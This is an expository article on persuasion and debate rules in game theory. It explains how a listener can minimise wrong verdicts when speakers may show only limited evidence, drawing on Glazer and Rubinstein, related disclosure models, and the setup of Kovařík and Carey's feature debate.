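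A listener might also leave some verdicts to chance. Glazer and Rubinstein prove in their 2006 paper that with one speaker this never reduces the number of mistakes. Suppose the listener rules for the speaker half the time when shown a certain piece of evidence. If the speaker deserves to win in at least half of the states in which they would rely on that evidence (weighted by probability), the listener makes no more mistakes by ruling for the speaker more often. Otherwise, the listener makes no more mistakes by always rejecting the evidence.

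Letting the listener decide partly by chance doesn't reduce mistakes in a sequential debate either. Suppose each combination of opening and reply gives debater 1 some probability of winning. The listener could instead pick a cut-off and rule for debater 1 whenever this probability reaches it. Averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, these definite rules produce the same number of mistakes as the original rule, so at least one of them produces no more mistakes than the original.

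The argument fails when the debaters speak simultaneously, because they may also choose at random. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a simultaneous debate in which a rule with coin tosses has an error of 5%, while every rule with definite winners has an error of at least 5.6%. This example differs from the five-aspect dispute, but it means the minimum of 4½ above holds only for tables that name a definite winner for each combination.

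### How mistakes fall as the limit rises

The next table compares the best rules under each limit. Its last column gives the mistakes of a listener who has no debaters and reads the same number of reports, chosen in advance. This listener follows the majority of the reports and tosses a coin if they are evenly split.

| Limit on arguments | Minimum mistakes | Probability of a wrong verdict | Mistakes without debaters |
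|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 16 | 50% | 16 |
| One | 10 | 31% | 10 |
| Two | 3 | 9% | 10 |
| Three | 0 | 0% | 6 |

The figure of 10 for a single argument and the last column are new calculations for this comparison and do not appear in Glazer and Rubinstein's papers. In the single-argument calculation, debater 1 wins by showing a favourable aspect from a set chosen beforehand. If the set contains only aspect 1, debater 1 wrongly wins in the five states where aspect 1 and at most one other are favourable, and wrongly loses in the five where aspect 1 is unfavourable but at least three others are favourable. If the set is {1, 2}, debater 1 wrongly wins in nine states and wrongly loses in one, where only aspects 3, 4 and 5 are favourable. Both sets give 10 mistakes. Sets of three, four and five aspects give 12, 14 and 15, because debater 1 can nearly always find something to show, and an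 empty set gives 16.

With one argument, the debater is of no use, since the listener does just as well by reading Monday's report alone. A second argument cuts the mistakes from 10 to 3 for a listener who hears an opening and a reply. It doesn't help a listener without debaters, because the two reports may disagree. The benefit also depends on the rule, since a listener who accepts any two aspects from one speaker still makes 10 mistakes.

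In the model, limiting a debate to two arguments makes the listener's verdict less reliable under all three procedures, as long as debaters can only show aspects in their own favour and verdicts are definite. The choice of rules can affect reliability as much as allowing an extra argument.

The percentage of wrong verdicts depends on how often disputes are close. All three mistakes under the best sequential rule occur among the 20 three-to-two states. The listener would therefore be wrong 15% of the time if every dispute were close and each of those states equally likely, and never if no dispute were close. The 9% in the table holds only if all 32 states are equally likely. Few real disputes come with a known list of states, let alone known probabilities, and Glazer and Rubinstein describe the model as "not meant to be realistic".

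Finding the best rule for a more realistic dispute is also much harder. Heckett and Conitzer show that a computer can quickly evaluate any given rule from a full description of the debate. But deciding whether a rule exists that would avoid all mistakes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. In a real dispute, the listener may have to choose a rule without knowing how far it is from the best one.

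## How a listener should read a reply under a limit

Under the best sequential rule, which makes three mistakes, the verdict depends on which arguments the debaters show, not just on how many. If debater 1 opens with aspect 1, debater 2 can win by replying with aspect 2 but not with aspect 3. Both replies prove equally much, because the five aspects are independent and carry equal weight, so a fair listener might be expected to treat them alike.

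### The debate consistency principle

Glazer and Rubinstein's *debate consistency principle* sounds like a minimal requirement for a sensible debate. Their 2001 paper rules out a debate in which *x* wins when *y* is the reply to it and *y* wins when *x* is the reply to it. The stricter version in their expository note requires that, of any two arguments, one be a persuasive reply to the other, "but not both".

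The best rule violates both versions. If debater 1 opens with aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 3, debater 1 wins, because the only winning reply to aspect 1 is aspect 2. Debater 1 also wins if the two aspects are swapped, because the only winning reply to aspect 3 is aspect 4. Debater 1 likewise wins in either order with aspects 1 and 4, and with aspects 3 and 5. With aspects 4 and 5, the rule violates only the stricter version, since each is a winning reply to the other.

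Glazer and Rubinstein prove, by counting winning replies, that every rule with only three mistakes violates the principle. Five aspects form ten pairs, and either version of the principle requires at least one winning reply in each pair, so there must be at least ten winning replies.

A three-mistake rule has fewer winning replies. The earlier count of mistakes shows that at least two of its openings must have a single winning reply, so debater 1 wins even when only the opening aspect and that reply support debater 1. If there are exactly two such openings, each of the other three must let debater 1 win in one more of the ten states where exactly three aspects support debater 1, which requires exactly two winning replies. That makes 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8 winning replies. The only other possibility is three openings with one winning reply and two with two, which makes seven. In at least two of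 the ten pairs of aspects, therefore, neither aspect is a winning reply to the other, and debater 1 wins by opening with either one if debater 2 answers with the other.

Glazer and Rubinstein don't calculate how much less reliable the verdict would be if the listener obeyed the principle. But the same method gives the answer for the stricter version, under which exactly ten replies win.

- If every opening has two winning replies, debater 1 can win in at most five of the ten states with three supporting aspects, which leaves five mistakes.
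- If one opening has a single winning reply, at most three others have exactly two. Debater 1 can then win in at most six of those states, and there are at least 1 + 4 mistakes.
- If two openings have a single winning reply, one of these aspects must answer the other, so the two pairs overlap and take care of only five states. At most two other openings add one each, for at least 2 + 3 mistakes.
- Three such openings lead to at least six mistakes, and an opening with no winning reply causes five by itself.

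A consistent listener makes at least five mistakes. The listener can make exactly five by arranging the aspects in a circle and requiring debater 2 to reply with one of the next two. But a listener who hears only one speaker can make only four, so a consistent listener would do better not to allow a reply.

### What a distant reply concedes

Suppose again that debater 1 opens with aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 3. The exchange directly shows one aspect in favor of each debater and leaves the other three unknown. The listener can also work out a third aspect from debater 2's choice of reply. Debater 2 wanted to win and knew that only aspect 2 would win the debate, so showing aspect 3 instead means that aspect 2 must support debater 1.

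The concession in a reply depends on the opening argument, so two equal arguments can differ in strength. If debater 2 answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, they concede aspect 2. If they answer aspect 3 with aspect 1, they concede aspect 4. Each concession helps debater 1, so debater 1 can win both times without contradiction.

In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, two debaters argue over whether education has improved in most of the world's capitals. One proves that it has got worse in Bangkok. The other has good news from Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, but has time for only one of them. If the listener expects a reply about the nearest city, a debater who answers with Brussels appears to admit that the news from Manila is bad. The listener can draw this inference even if Manila doesn't resemble Bangkok in any way that matters to the dispute, as long as everyone expects to hear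 about Manila next.

Most of the students whom Glazer and Rubinstein surveyed preferred the nearer reply. This suggests that people prefer some replies to others that are equally informative, but it doesn't show that they use the best rule. Aspect 3 fails as a reply to aspect 4 under the three-mistake rule, even though the two are adjacent.

In ordinary conversation, people also read more into a remark than its literal content. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this with a "cooperative principle", under which listeners assume that the speaker is trying to help. That assumption fails in a debate, but the inference about aspect 2 still works because debater 2 is trying to win and would have used a winning reply if there had been one.

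The same reasoning can help a listener who hears only one speaker. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, show that when a party can prove only some of their private information, rules limiting their choice of what to disclose can make the disclosure more informative. In Glazer and Rubinstein's reading of the model, the truth is either high or low with equal probability, and the speaker sees several signals that are each more likely than not to match it. The speaker wants the listener to believe "high" and can show one signal. Under the best rule, the signals have a fixed order, and a listener who is shown signal *k* concludes that signals 1 to *k* − 1 were all low.

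Suppose there are three signals, each correct with probability 2/3. Without an order, the speaker shows any high signal, and the listener learns only that at least one of the three was high. The probability of "high" rises from 50% to 58%. With an order, it depends on which signal the speaker shows:

| What the speaker shows | What the listener infers | Probability of "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | Signal 1 is high | 67% |
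| Signal 2 | Signal 1 is low, signal 2 is high | 50% |
| Signal 3 | Signals 1 and 2 are low, signal 3 is high | 33% |
| Nothing | All three are low | 11% |

The speaker does best by showing the earliest high signal, so the listener's inferences are correct. In this example, the average probability that the listener gives to the wrong answer falls slightly, from 44% to 42%. It would be 36% if the listener saw all three signals.

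### Whether the listener needs commitment

So far the listener has announced a rule and kept to it. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a listener who is free to choose after hearing both arguments, and they find an equilibrium in which this listener gives the same verdicts as the rule.

In this equilibrium, debater 1 opens with the lowest-numbered aspect to which debater 2 has no winning reply. If there is none, debater 1 opens with the lowest-numbered aspect that supports debater 1. Debater 2 gives the lowest-numbered winning reply or, if there is none, the lowest-numbered aspect that supports debater 2. A listener who knows these strategies can work out which states fit what the debaters said. The table shows the results for some exchanges that open with aspect 1 or 3.

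| Opening | Reply | What else the listener infers | Chance that debater 1 deserves to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | At least one of 3 and 4, and at least one of 4 and 5, support debater 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 supports debater 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 and 3 support debater 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 supports debater 1, and at least one of 2 and 5 supports debater 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 and 2 support debater 2 | 0% |

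In the first row, debater 1 opened with aspect 1 even though debater 2 had the winning reply, so debater 1 cannot have had a safe opening. Opening with aspect 3 would have been safe if aspects 3 and 4 had both supported debater 1, and opening with aspect 5 would have been safe if aspects 1, 4 and 5 had all supported debater 1. Ruling out those cases leaves five states, and debater 1 has a majority in only one of them, (1, 2, 1, 2, 1). The listener therefore rules for debater 2, as the rule requires. In the other rows too, the rule prescribes the verdict that is more likely to be correct.

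The equilibrium depends on what debater 2 does when the debate is already lost. In the state (2, 2, 1, 1, 2), debater 1 opens with aspect 3, and debater 2 has aspects 1, 2 and 5, none of which is a winning reply. In the equilibrium, debater 2 shows aspect 1, but aspect 5 would do no worse. If debater 2 answered aspect 3 with aspect 5 in this state and no other, the listener would know that debater 1 had only two aspects and would want to overturn the verdict. A committed listener doesn't have this problem, because the verdict doesn't depend on which useless reply a losing debater chooses.

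The earlier result that a listener facing one speaker needs no commitment assumes that the speaker behaves suitably. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper illustrates this with a television producer who wants a guest with firm views. The candidate may be a hawk (20%), a dove (20%), a pretender who can talk like either (30%), or an ignorant person who can only stay silent (30%). The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who takes a position, which is wrong only for the pretender. But if the pretender always talks like a dove, a candidate who sounds like a dove is probably the pretender, and the producer will want to send them away.

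If the pretender instead chooses between the two roles by tossing a coin, a candidate who sounds like a dove is a real dove with probability 4/7, and the producer is happy to keep to the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "knife-edge condition", but the rule holds as long as the pretender plays the dove between one third and two thirds of the time.

A listener who cannot commit to a rule also has no way to choose among equilibria. The five-aspect debate has another equilibrium, based on the convention of going through the aspects in numerical order, which results in seven mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein call this convention "particularly natural".

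Most of the difference between the two equilibria comes from a single exchange, in which debater 1 opens with aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 2. In the natural equilibrium, debater 1 opens with aspect 1 whenever possible, however weak the case, so the listener learns nothing from the choice of opening. Eight states remain possible after the exchange. Each debater deserves to win in four of them, so either verdict is wrong in four. In the three-mistake equilibrium, debater 1 would have opened differently if a safer argument had been available. The same exchange therefore leaves only five possible states, and the listener errs in one. A listener who can announce a rule beforehand can make the debaters expect the better equilibrium. Without an announcement, the debaters may well play the natural one.

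### Longer exchanges without commitment

The main example in *Long Persuasion Games*, by Françoise Forges and Frédéric Koessler, shows how an expert can gain from several rounds of talk with an uncommitted listener. Two states, A and B, are equally likely. The expert knows which is true and can prove it, and the listener chooses one of five actions. Each cell below gives the expert's payoff and then the listener's.

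| Action | In state A | In state B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 10 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 7 | 0, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 9 | 5, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 10 | 6, 0 |

If the expert says nothing, the listener takes the safe action, 3, and the expert gets 0. Unproven talk doesn't change this, however long it lasts. If the expert can send one message, which may include proof, there is an equilibrium with full disclosure. The listener then gets 10, while the expert gets 2 in state A and 1 in state B. In the expert's best equilibrium with a single message, the expert gets 2 in either state.

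With three rounds, the expert can get 3 in either state. The expert first gives an unproven hint that is correct three times out of four. If the hint points to B, the listener takes action 2. If it points to A, the expert and the listener toss a fair coin by each naming one of two words at the same moment. A match counts as heads, so neither can bias the result alone. On heads, the listener takes action 4. On tails, the expert proves the state, and the listener takes the best action for it.

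The possibility of later proof makes the expert's hint honest enough to be useful. If the listener always took action 4 after a hint of A, the expert would hint A in both states, because action 4 gives the expert a higher payoff than action 2. The coin toss lowers the expert's average payoff from hinting A to (4 + 2)/2 = 3 in state A and (5 + 1)/2 = 3 in state B. Hinting B also yields 3, so the expert has no reason to distort the hint.

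The listener gets 8.3125 on average from this exchange, compared with 7 from no talk, 7.5 from the expert's preferred single-message equilibrium, and 10 from full disclosure. Whether the delay hurts the listener therefore depends on what would have happened without it. Forges and Koessler note that every equilibrium payoff in a shorter exchange is also possible in a longer one. Extra rounds therefore don't rule out full disclosure, but they add outcomes that the expert may prefer to it.

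Unlike the debaters in the five-aspect model, who want one fixed verdict whatever the truth is, this expert likes action 1 best in state A and action 5 best in state B. Both the expert and the listener prefer full disclosure to action 3. Without some common interest of this kind, the compromise would be impossible.

Koessler, Laclau and colleagues (2022), in *Long information design*, consider two informants with opposite preferences who control independent pieces of information and can disclose them over many stages. In their application, two sellers compete by demonstrating products to a buyer, who is the listener. The buyer learns more if each seller can disclose only at a time fixed in advance than if the exchange is open-ended, and learns most when the sellers take turns and the initial favourite goes last.

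### Rules that people can put into words

One objection to the three-mistake rule is that nobody seems to use anything like it. Glazer and Rubinstein reply that people state their rules of argument in ordinary language, using distinctions natural to the subject. In the dispute about capitals, an obvious distinction is between the Far East and everywhere else. The three-mistake rule cannot be stated in these terms without naming individual cities. That leaves the seven-mistake rule, which divides the cities into a group of three and a group of two and here requires a debater to answer a city with another from the same region.

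In an expository note, Glazer and Rubinstein work out the best reply rules for several vocabularies, with five people as the aspects. If the five are two married couples and a single person, one of the best rules is to answer a married person with their spouse. Debater 1 then wins by having both members of a couple. Debater 1 therefore wrongly wins in the two states where they have a couple and nobody else, and wrongly loses in the four states where they have the single person and one member of each couple.

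The next table compares these reply rules with the best one-speaker rule in the same vocabulary. The two figures of 6 for one speaker come from new calculations.

| What the listener can refer to | One speaker shows two | Opening and reply |
|---|---|---|
| A group of three and a group of two | 4 | 7 |
| A group of four and one person apart | 6 | 9 |
| Two couples and a single person | 6 | 6 |
| Neighbours on a line | 5 | 5 |
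| Higher and lower rank | 10 | 10 |

The reply rule never beats the one-speaker rule here, and it does clearly worse with the two groupings. The advantage of hearing a reply in the five-aspect model therefore seems to depend on being able to state an irregular rule. A tournament organiser can do this by giving both debaters a printed list of winning replies. Friends arguing about television would probably find it hard, so their listener may do better to hear only one of them.

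Lipman (1999), in *Comments on Rubinstein's Economics and Language*, explains that the equilibrium approach leaves out the structure of real languages. If usage in equilibrium is all that gives a sentence its meaning, "I live in Wisconsin and it is cold" could mean something about hunger and Israel. Lipman suggests that limited memory may be one reason for this structure. The same point applies to persuasion rules, since "Answer with the same region" is easier to remember than a list of eight unrelated winning replies.

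Many simple words are vague, which creates another difficulty. Lipman's example is "tall", which has no exact height at which it begins to apply. The counts of mistakes above rely on the debaters and the listener agreeing on which aspects are neighbours or belong to the same group. If a debater answers Brussels with Cairo and considers the two cities close, but the listener doesn't, the listener will infer a concession that the debater didn't make.

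## Larger disputes and a single speaker

With five aspects, a listener can write every accepted pair on a card, but many disputes involve dozens of facts. Chevaleyre and Maudet extend the one-speaker model to these larger disputes. There are *n* aspects, and the speaker may show only *k* of them. The speaker still deserves to win if a majority of the *n* aspects support the speaker's side.

The persuasion rule is again a list of accepted sets, now with *k* aspects each, and the speaker wins by showing any one of these sets. The listener can still make minority errors (wrongful wins) and majority errors (wrongful losses).

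Suppose there are five aspects and the list contains only {1, 2} and {2, 3}. This list produces two minority errors, in the states where the speaker has one of these pairs and nothing else, and six majority errors, in {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 5}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 4, 5}. (Chevaleyre and Maudet list only four of the six.) Adding sets to a list can only create minority errors and remove majority errors, so the listener has to balance the two.

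### Any *k* aspects, or one named set

The longest possible list accepts every set of *k* aspects. A speaker with a majority always wins under this rule, so all the errors are minority errors. They occur in every state where the speaker has at least *k* aspects but no majority. For odd *n*, the probability of a wrong verdict is

[C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*n*, (*n* − 1)/2)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* aspects from *n*.

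The shortest useful list allows only one set, such as aspects 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the probability of a wrong verdict under both rules when there are 21 aspects. The last column gives new figures for the earlier comparison with a listener who has no speaker and follows the majority of *k* reports.

| *k* | Any *k* aspects | One named set of *k* | Reading *k* reports without a speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
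| 1 | 50.0% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 43.5% | 36.6% |
| 7 | 46.1% | 49.3% | 29.6% |
| 8 | 40.5% | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| 9 | 30.8% | 49.8% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 16.8% | 49.9% | 26.5% |
| 11 | 0% | 50.0% | 23.5% |

A listener who asks for any seven aspects learns almost nothing, because the speaker has fewer than seven in only 4% of states. Even a listener who asks for ten, one short of a majority, reaches the wrong verdict about one time in six. In a larger dispute with 101 aspects, a listener who asks for any 45 is still wrong about 38% of the time.

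Chevaleyre and Maudet prove that if the listener names one set of aspects for the speaker to show, the error never falls as the set gets larger. Always ruling against the speaker is wrong half the time, and naming a set improves on this only when the speaker can show every aspect in it. With 21 aspects, a speaker who can show aspect 1 deserves to win 59% of the time. If the listener asks for aspect 2 as well, this rises to 68%, but the speaker can meet the demand in a quarter of states instead of half. The two effects cancel exactly, so naming one aspect gives the same error as naming two. Naming a third raises the 68% to 76% but again halves the speaker's chance of meeting the demand, and the error rises.

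### Lists between the extremes

For five aspects, the best one-speaker rule divided them into two groups and required the speaker to present a pair from either group. Chevaleyre and Maudet simulated similar rules for 21 aspects, where the speaker had to present three aspects from the same group. The error fell from 47% with three groups to 36% with five, 26% with six and 21% with seven.

With seven groups, each group is a separate triple, and the speaker needs one complete triple to win. The error can be counted exactly in this case. Of the 2,097,152 states, the speaker wrongly wins in 400,722 and wrongly loses in 175,689, an error rate of 27.5%. This is higher than the simulation's estimate, but still much lower than the rate for accepting any three aspects, and lower than the rate for reading three reports without a speaker.

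Chevaleyre and Maudet also generated lists at random. They report an error of about 8% for 100,000 random sets of nine aspects, but this number of sets is probably ten times too high. If the listener accepted 100,000 of the 293,930 possible sets, a speaker with ten aspects would nearly always hold a complete set, and the error would be about 21%. With 10,000 sets, a speaker with ten aspects holds a complete set 29% of the time, and one with eleven aspects 85% of the time, so the expected error is about 8%. A speaker who may show nine aspects can therefore give the listener a fairly reliable verdict without proving a majority.

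A theorem about logical formulas suggests how this continues in very large disputes. A list of accepted sets is a formula of the form "(1 and 2 and 3) or (4 and 5 and 6) or …", which computer scientists call a *disjunctive normal form*. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (Yang and Tan, 2020) proves that such a formula can match the majority verdict with an error proportional to ε when each set contains about √*n*/ε aspects. When the size of the dispute quadruples, showing twice as many aspects is therefore enough to keep the same accuracy, whereas proving a majority would take four times as many.

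The proof picks about 0.69 × 2ʷ sets at random, each with *w* aspects. If the aspects are evenly split, the speaker has a roughly 50% chance of holding no complete set. The verdict changes quickly around an even split because a set needs all *w* of its aspects, so a slightly larger share of supporting aspects makes every set much more likely to be complete. If each set becomes four times as likely to be complete, the chance of holding none falls from 50% to about 6%. If each becomes a quarter as likely, the chance rises to 84%.

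The difficulty is that the list grows exponentially with *w*. Chevaleyre and Maudet call a rule "natural" if a designer can state it simply in ordinary language, and a random list of 10,000 sets fails this test. The speaker would also have to search the list for a set that they hold. A dispute can therefore have an accurate rule that no listener or speaker could use in practice.

### How high to set the bar

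When aspects are measurements instead of yes-or-no facts, a listener can also adjust how good the evidence must be. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper gives an example in which a speaker has completed two tasks. Each task's score, from 0 to 1, is the proportion of the population that did worse, and the two scores are independent. The speaker deserves to win if the scores add up to at least 1, but is allowed to show only one.

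A listener might accept any score of at least 1/2, since that is above average. Every deserving speaker scores that high, but so does a speaker with 0.6 on one task and 0.1 on the other. The verdict is wrong with probability 1/4.

Suppose the listener raises the bar to *z*. Undeserving speakers with one score above the bar make up (1 − *z*)² of all speakers, and deserving speakers with both scores below it make up (2*z* − 1)²/2. The total error is smallest at *z* = 2/3, where it equals 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. The higher bar rejects some deserving speakers, such as one with two scores of 0.6, but keeps out more undeserving ones.

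To prove that no other rule does better, Glazer and Rubinstein use what they call the *L-principle*. For example, suppose a deserving speaker has scores of 0.6 and 0.5, one undeserving speaker has 0.6 and 0.17, and another has 0.27 and 0.5. Whichever score the deserving speaker shows, one of the others could show it too. The listener must either reject both scores and wrongly turn down the deserving speaker, or accept at least one and wrongly accept an undeserving speaker who has it. The error probabilities for these three speakers must therefore add up to at least 1. On a graph of the two scores, the three points form an L.

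More generally, an L consists of one state in which the speaker should win and a group of states in which the speaker should lose. Every piece of evidence available in the winning state is also available in at least one of the losing states. In the two-task example, Glazer and Rubinstein cover half of the square of possible scores with non-overlapping Ls. Each L has three points, so the error is at least a third of that half, or 1/6. The bar of 2/3 achieves this minimum.

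The listener would still want to keep this bar after seeing the evidence. Suppose the speaker shows the better of the two scores, *t*. The hidden score is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *t*, and the speaker deserves to win if the hidden score is at least 1 − *t*. For *t* of at least 1/2, this has probability (2*t* − 1)/*t*, which is 33% for a score of 0.6, 50% for 2/3 and 75% for 0.8. A score of 0.6 is above average, but if it is the better of the two, the speaker probably deserves to lose.

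The L-principle also applies to the five-aspect dispute. The state {1, 2, 3} forms an L with {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and there are ten such Ls. Adding their inequalities shows that the mistakes in states with three aspects, plus three times the mistakes in states with two, must be at least 10. With whole mistakes, the minimum total is four, as before. If mistakes could be fractions, the inequality would allow as few as 3⅓. The proof therefore also needs the earlier result that leaving a verdict to chance never helps a listener who hears one speaker. That result is applied repeatedly until every verdict is definite.

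Another example in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper shows that a strong piece of evidence can be of little use to the listener. A speaker observes three independent numbers between 0 and 1, deserves to win if at least two exceed 1/2, and may show the listener only one. An optimal rule for the listener is to ask for the first number and accept the speaker's case if it exceeds 1/2, which gives the wrong verdict a quarter of the time. Under this rule, 0.9 is no more persuasive than 0.6, because neither value gives any information about the other two numbers.

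### When the listener chooses what to check

Chance becomes useful when the speaker talks first and the listener then chooses what to check, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model. There, the speaker makes a claim about two aspects and the listener can check only one.

In one example, a lawyer argues that a suspect should go free because two witnesses contradict each other. The judge wants to release the suspect if the witnesses do contradict each other, but has time to question only one of them. Suppose each witness reports seeing a red, blue or green car, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The witnesses agree in three of the combinations, and in those cases the suspect should stay in custody.

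If the lawyer knows which witness the judge will question, the lawyer can lie about the other without being caught. The lawyer's statement then adds nothing, and the judge has to rely on one testimony. The best rule based on one testimony is to release the suspect if the lawyer can point to a witness who did not say "red". This gives the wrong verdict when both witnesses say "blue" and when both say "green", which together make up 22% of cases.

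The judge does better by asking the lawyer to state both testimonies and then tossing a coin to decide which witness to question. If the witnesses contradict each other, the lawyer can tell the truth and always wins. If both named the same colour, the lawyer has to misreport one of them and gets caught half the time. This happens in three of the nine cases, so the expected number of mistakes is 3 × ½ = 1.5, an error rate of 17%. With ten possible colours, the coin toss reduces the error rate from 9% to 5%.

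The coin works because the lawyer must describe both testimonies before learning which one the judge will check. The judge thus gets information about two aspects while checking only one. An informed opponent could do better still by pointing to the false testimony. Tossing a coin over the verdict is different, and Glazer and Rubinstein show that it does not help in the 2004 model either.

In a dispute with three yes-or-no aspects, the speaker deserves to win if at least two support their case. If the speaker picks one aspect to show, the best rule makes two mistakes across the eight states. If the speaker instead claims that two aspects support their case and the listener checks one of them at random, the speaker wrongly wins half the time in each of the three states with exactly one supporting aspect, for an expected total of 1.5 mistakes. By the L-principle, no rule makes fewer. The listener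 sees the value of only one aspect in both cases.

A random check isn't always better. In the two-task example, an undeserving speaker can exaggerate one score and escape detection half the time, so random checking gives the wrong verdict with probability 1/4, compared with 1/6 for the bar of 2/3. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that such bars are optimal when higher scores always strengthen the speaker's case, all pairs of scores are equally likely, and the pairs that deserve rejection form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. In the witness example, no bar can be set because no testimony is good or bad for the suspect by itself.

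With two aspects, the listener never needs more than a fair coin, and the error never has to exceed one third. Let δ be the probability that the speaker deserves to win. A listener who rejects everyone is wrong with probability δ, and one who checks a random aspect is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. Both equal one third at δ = 1/3, and for any other δ one of them is smaller.

### When the speaker chooses among many facts

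Glazer and Rubinstein's results depend on who can commit to what. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) summarises an extension by Itai Sher, in which the results on definite verdicts and on commitment still hold for more than two actions if the listener's payoff is a concave function of the speaker's. In *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022), the speaker wants to inform the listener as well as persuade them. Without commitment, even a small desire to persuade can cause a significant loss of information.

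In *Selected Facts*, Antić and Chakraborty (2024) let the speaker commit to a policy for choosing facts, while the listener judges each report on its merits. In their example, a politician wants a bill to pass whatever its effects. The politician must reveal truthfully whether it helps or hurts one of three citizens, but can choose which one. The listener wants the bill to pass only if it helps a majority. The two cases in which all three citizens gain or all three lose have probability 1/6 each and count double. The other six have probability 1/9 each.

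If the bill helps only one citizen, the politician names that citizen. If it helps everyone, the politician names one at random. A listener who hears that citizen 1 benefits therefore faces a one-third chance of a double gain and a two-thirds chance of a single loss. These average out to zero, so the listener is just willing to pass the bill. The politician treats harmful facts the same way. If the bill hurts only one citizen, the politician names that citizen, and the listener infers that the other two probably benefit. As a result, the bill passes in all eight cases, and the listener's average payoff is zero. This would not work if the politician had to reveal two facts, because a bill that hurts everyone shares no pair of facts with a good one.

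Antić and Chakraborty find that the listener in problems like this does best by fixing in advance which *k* aspects the speaker must reveal. If the politician must always report on citizen 1, the listener's average payoff rises from 0 to 4/9, compared with 2/3 for a listener who knows everything. In the five-aspect model, by contrast, the listener makes ten mistakes by naming a single pair but only four with a good list of pairs for the speaker to choose from. The results differ because the listener in the five-aspect model also announces which evidence will win, so the speaker's choice is informative. Antić and Chakraborty's listener can restrict the topic but cannot commit to rejecting a report that looks just good enough.

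The number of facts available to the speaker matters as well as the number shown. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies a speaker who has *N* pieces of evidence and can show at most *K*. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow, and the speaker always wants the listener to think it is red. The speaker sees *N* balls drawn from the urn with replacement, each marked with a letter from A to D. An A is the best evidence for red. It appears on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow one. In the equilibrium the paper studies, the speaker shows the *K* balls that are the strongest evidence for red.

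Farina and colleagues measure how much the listener learns as the correlation between the urn's colour and the listener's guess, where 1 means the guess is always correct. Their model predicts the following values.

| Balls shown | No choice (*N* = *K*) | 10 balls available | 50 balls available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

Farina and colleagues prove that, for any fixed *N*, raising the limit *K*, for example from one ball to three, makes this equilibrium more informative. A larger *N* can make it more or less informative. With ten balls to choose from, a speaker can show three As about 90% of the time if the urn is red but only 7% of the time if it is yellow, so three As are strong evidence that the urn is red. With fifty balls, a speaker with a yellow urn can show three As 89% of the time, so they are very weak evidence. For any fixed *K*, the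 correlation falls towards zero as *N* grows.

The listener in this model sees the letters on the balls but not the order in which the speaker drew them. If the speaker had to show the first three balls drawn, the correlation would be 0.70 for any *N*. That is lower than when the speaker chooses freely among ten balls, but much higher than when the speaker chooses freely among fifty. Whether to let a speaker choose the evidence therefore depends on how much evidence there is.

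Farina and colleagues assume that the listener knows *N*, although they show that the main pattern also holds in a simple case where only the speaker knows it. A reader of a newspaper or a company report usually doesn't know how many unfavourable facts the writer left out. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models a speaker who can repeat an experiment a number of times that the listener doesn't know, and who shows only the most favourable result. Under suitable conditions, this speaker does as well as one who could commit in advance to a reporting policy.

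The limit can also lie in the speaker's imagination. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (2012), speakers may lie freely but have trouble inventing a false story that meets the listener's conditions. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) again has two opposed speakers, but limits the exposure that each fact receives. Each speaker decides which of their own facts to disclose, and loses the exposure assigned to any fact they withhold. Withholding a fact therefore has a disadvantage even though this listener draws no conclusion from silence and only averages the evidence according to a fixed rule.

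## A listener who takes arguments at face value

Kovařík and Carey study a listener who, unlike most of those discussed so far, never asks why a debater showed one fact rather than another. This listener treats each revealed fact as if it had turned up by chance, and so learns nothing from what a debater leaves out. They call their model a *feature debate* and use it to find out which questions such a listener can settle in a limited number of rounds.

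### How a feature debate works

A state is now an endless list of features. Each feature, unlike the five aspects, is a number between 0 and 1, and many are irrelevant to the question. The answer to the question is the value of a function *f* of the state, also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, *f* is always 1 or 0. The debate has five steps.

1. Both debaters see the state. At the same moment, each picks an answer between 0 and 1 to defend.
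2. A coin toss decides who argues first.
3. The debaters take turns for *N* rounds. Each turn reveals the true value of one feature that nobody has revealed yet, so the listener sees 2*N* features.
4. The listener's verdict is an estimate: the average value of *f* over all states that fit the revealed features, weighted by how probable they were to begin with. Statisticians call this the *posterior mean*.
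5. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins. Each debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from the estimate minus their own.

If the estimate is 0.7, for example, an answer of 0.6 beats an answer of 0.9 and earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of *f*. Kovařík and Carey mostly look at the largest error that good play can produce in any state, a stricter test than the average number of mistakes.

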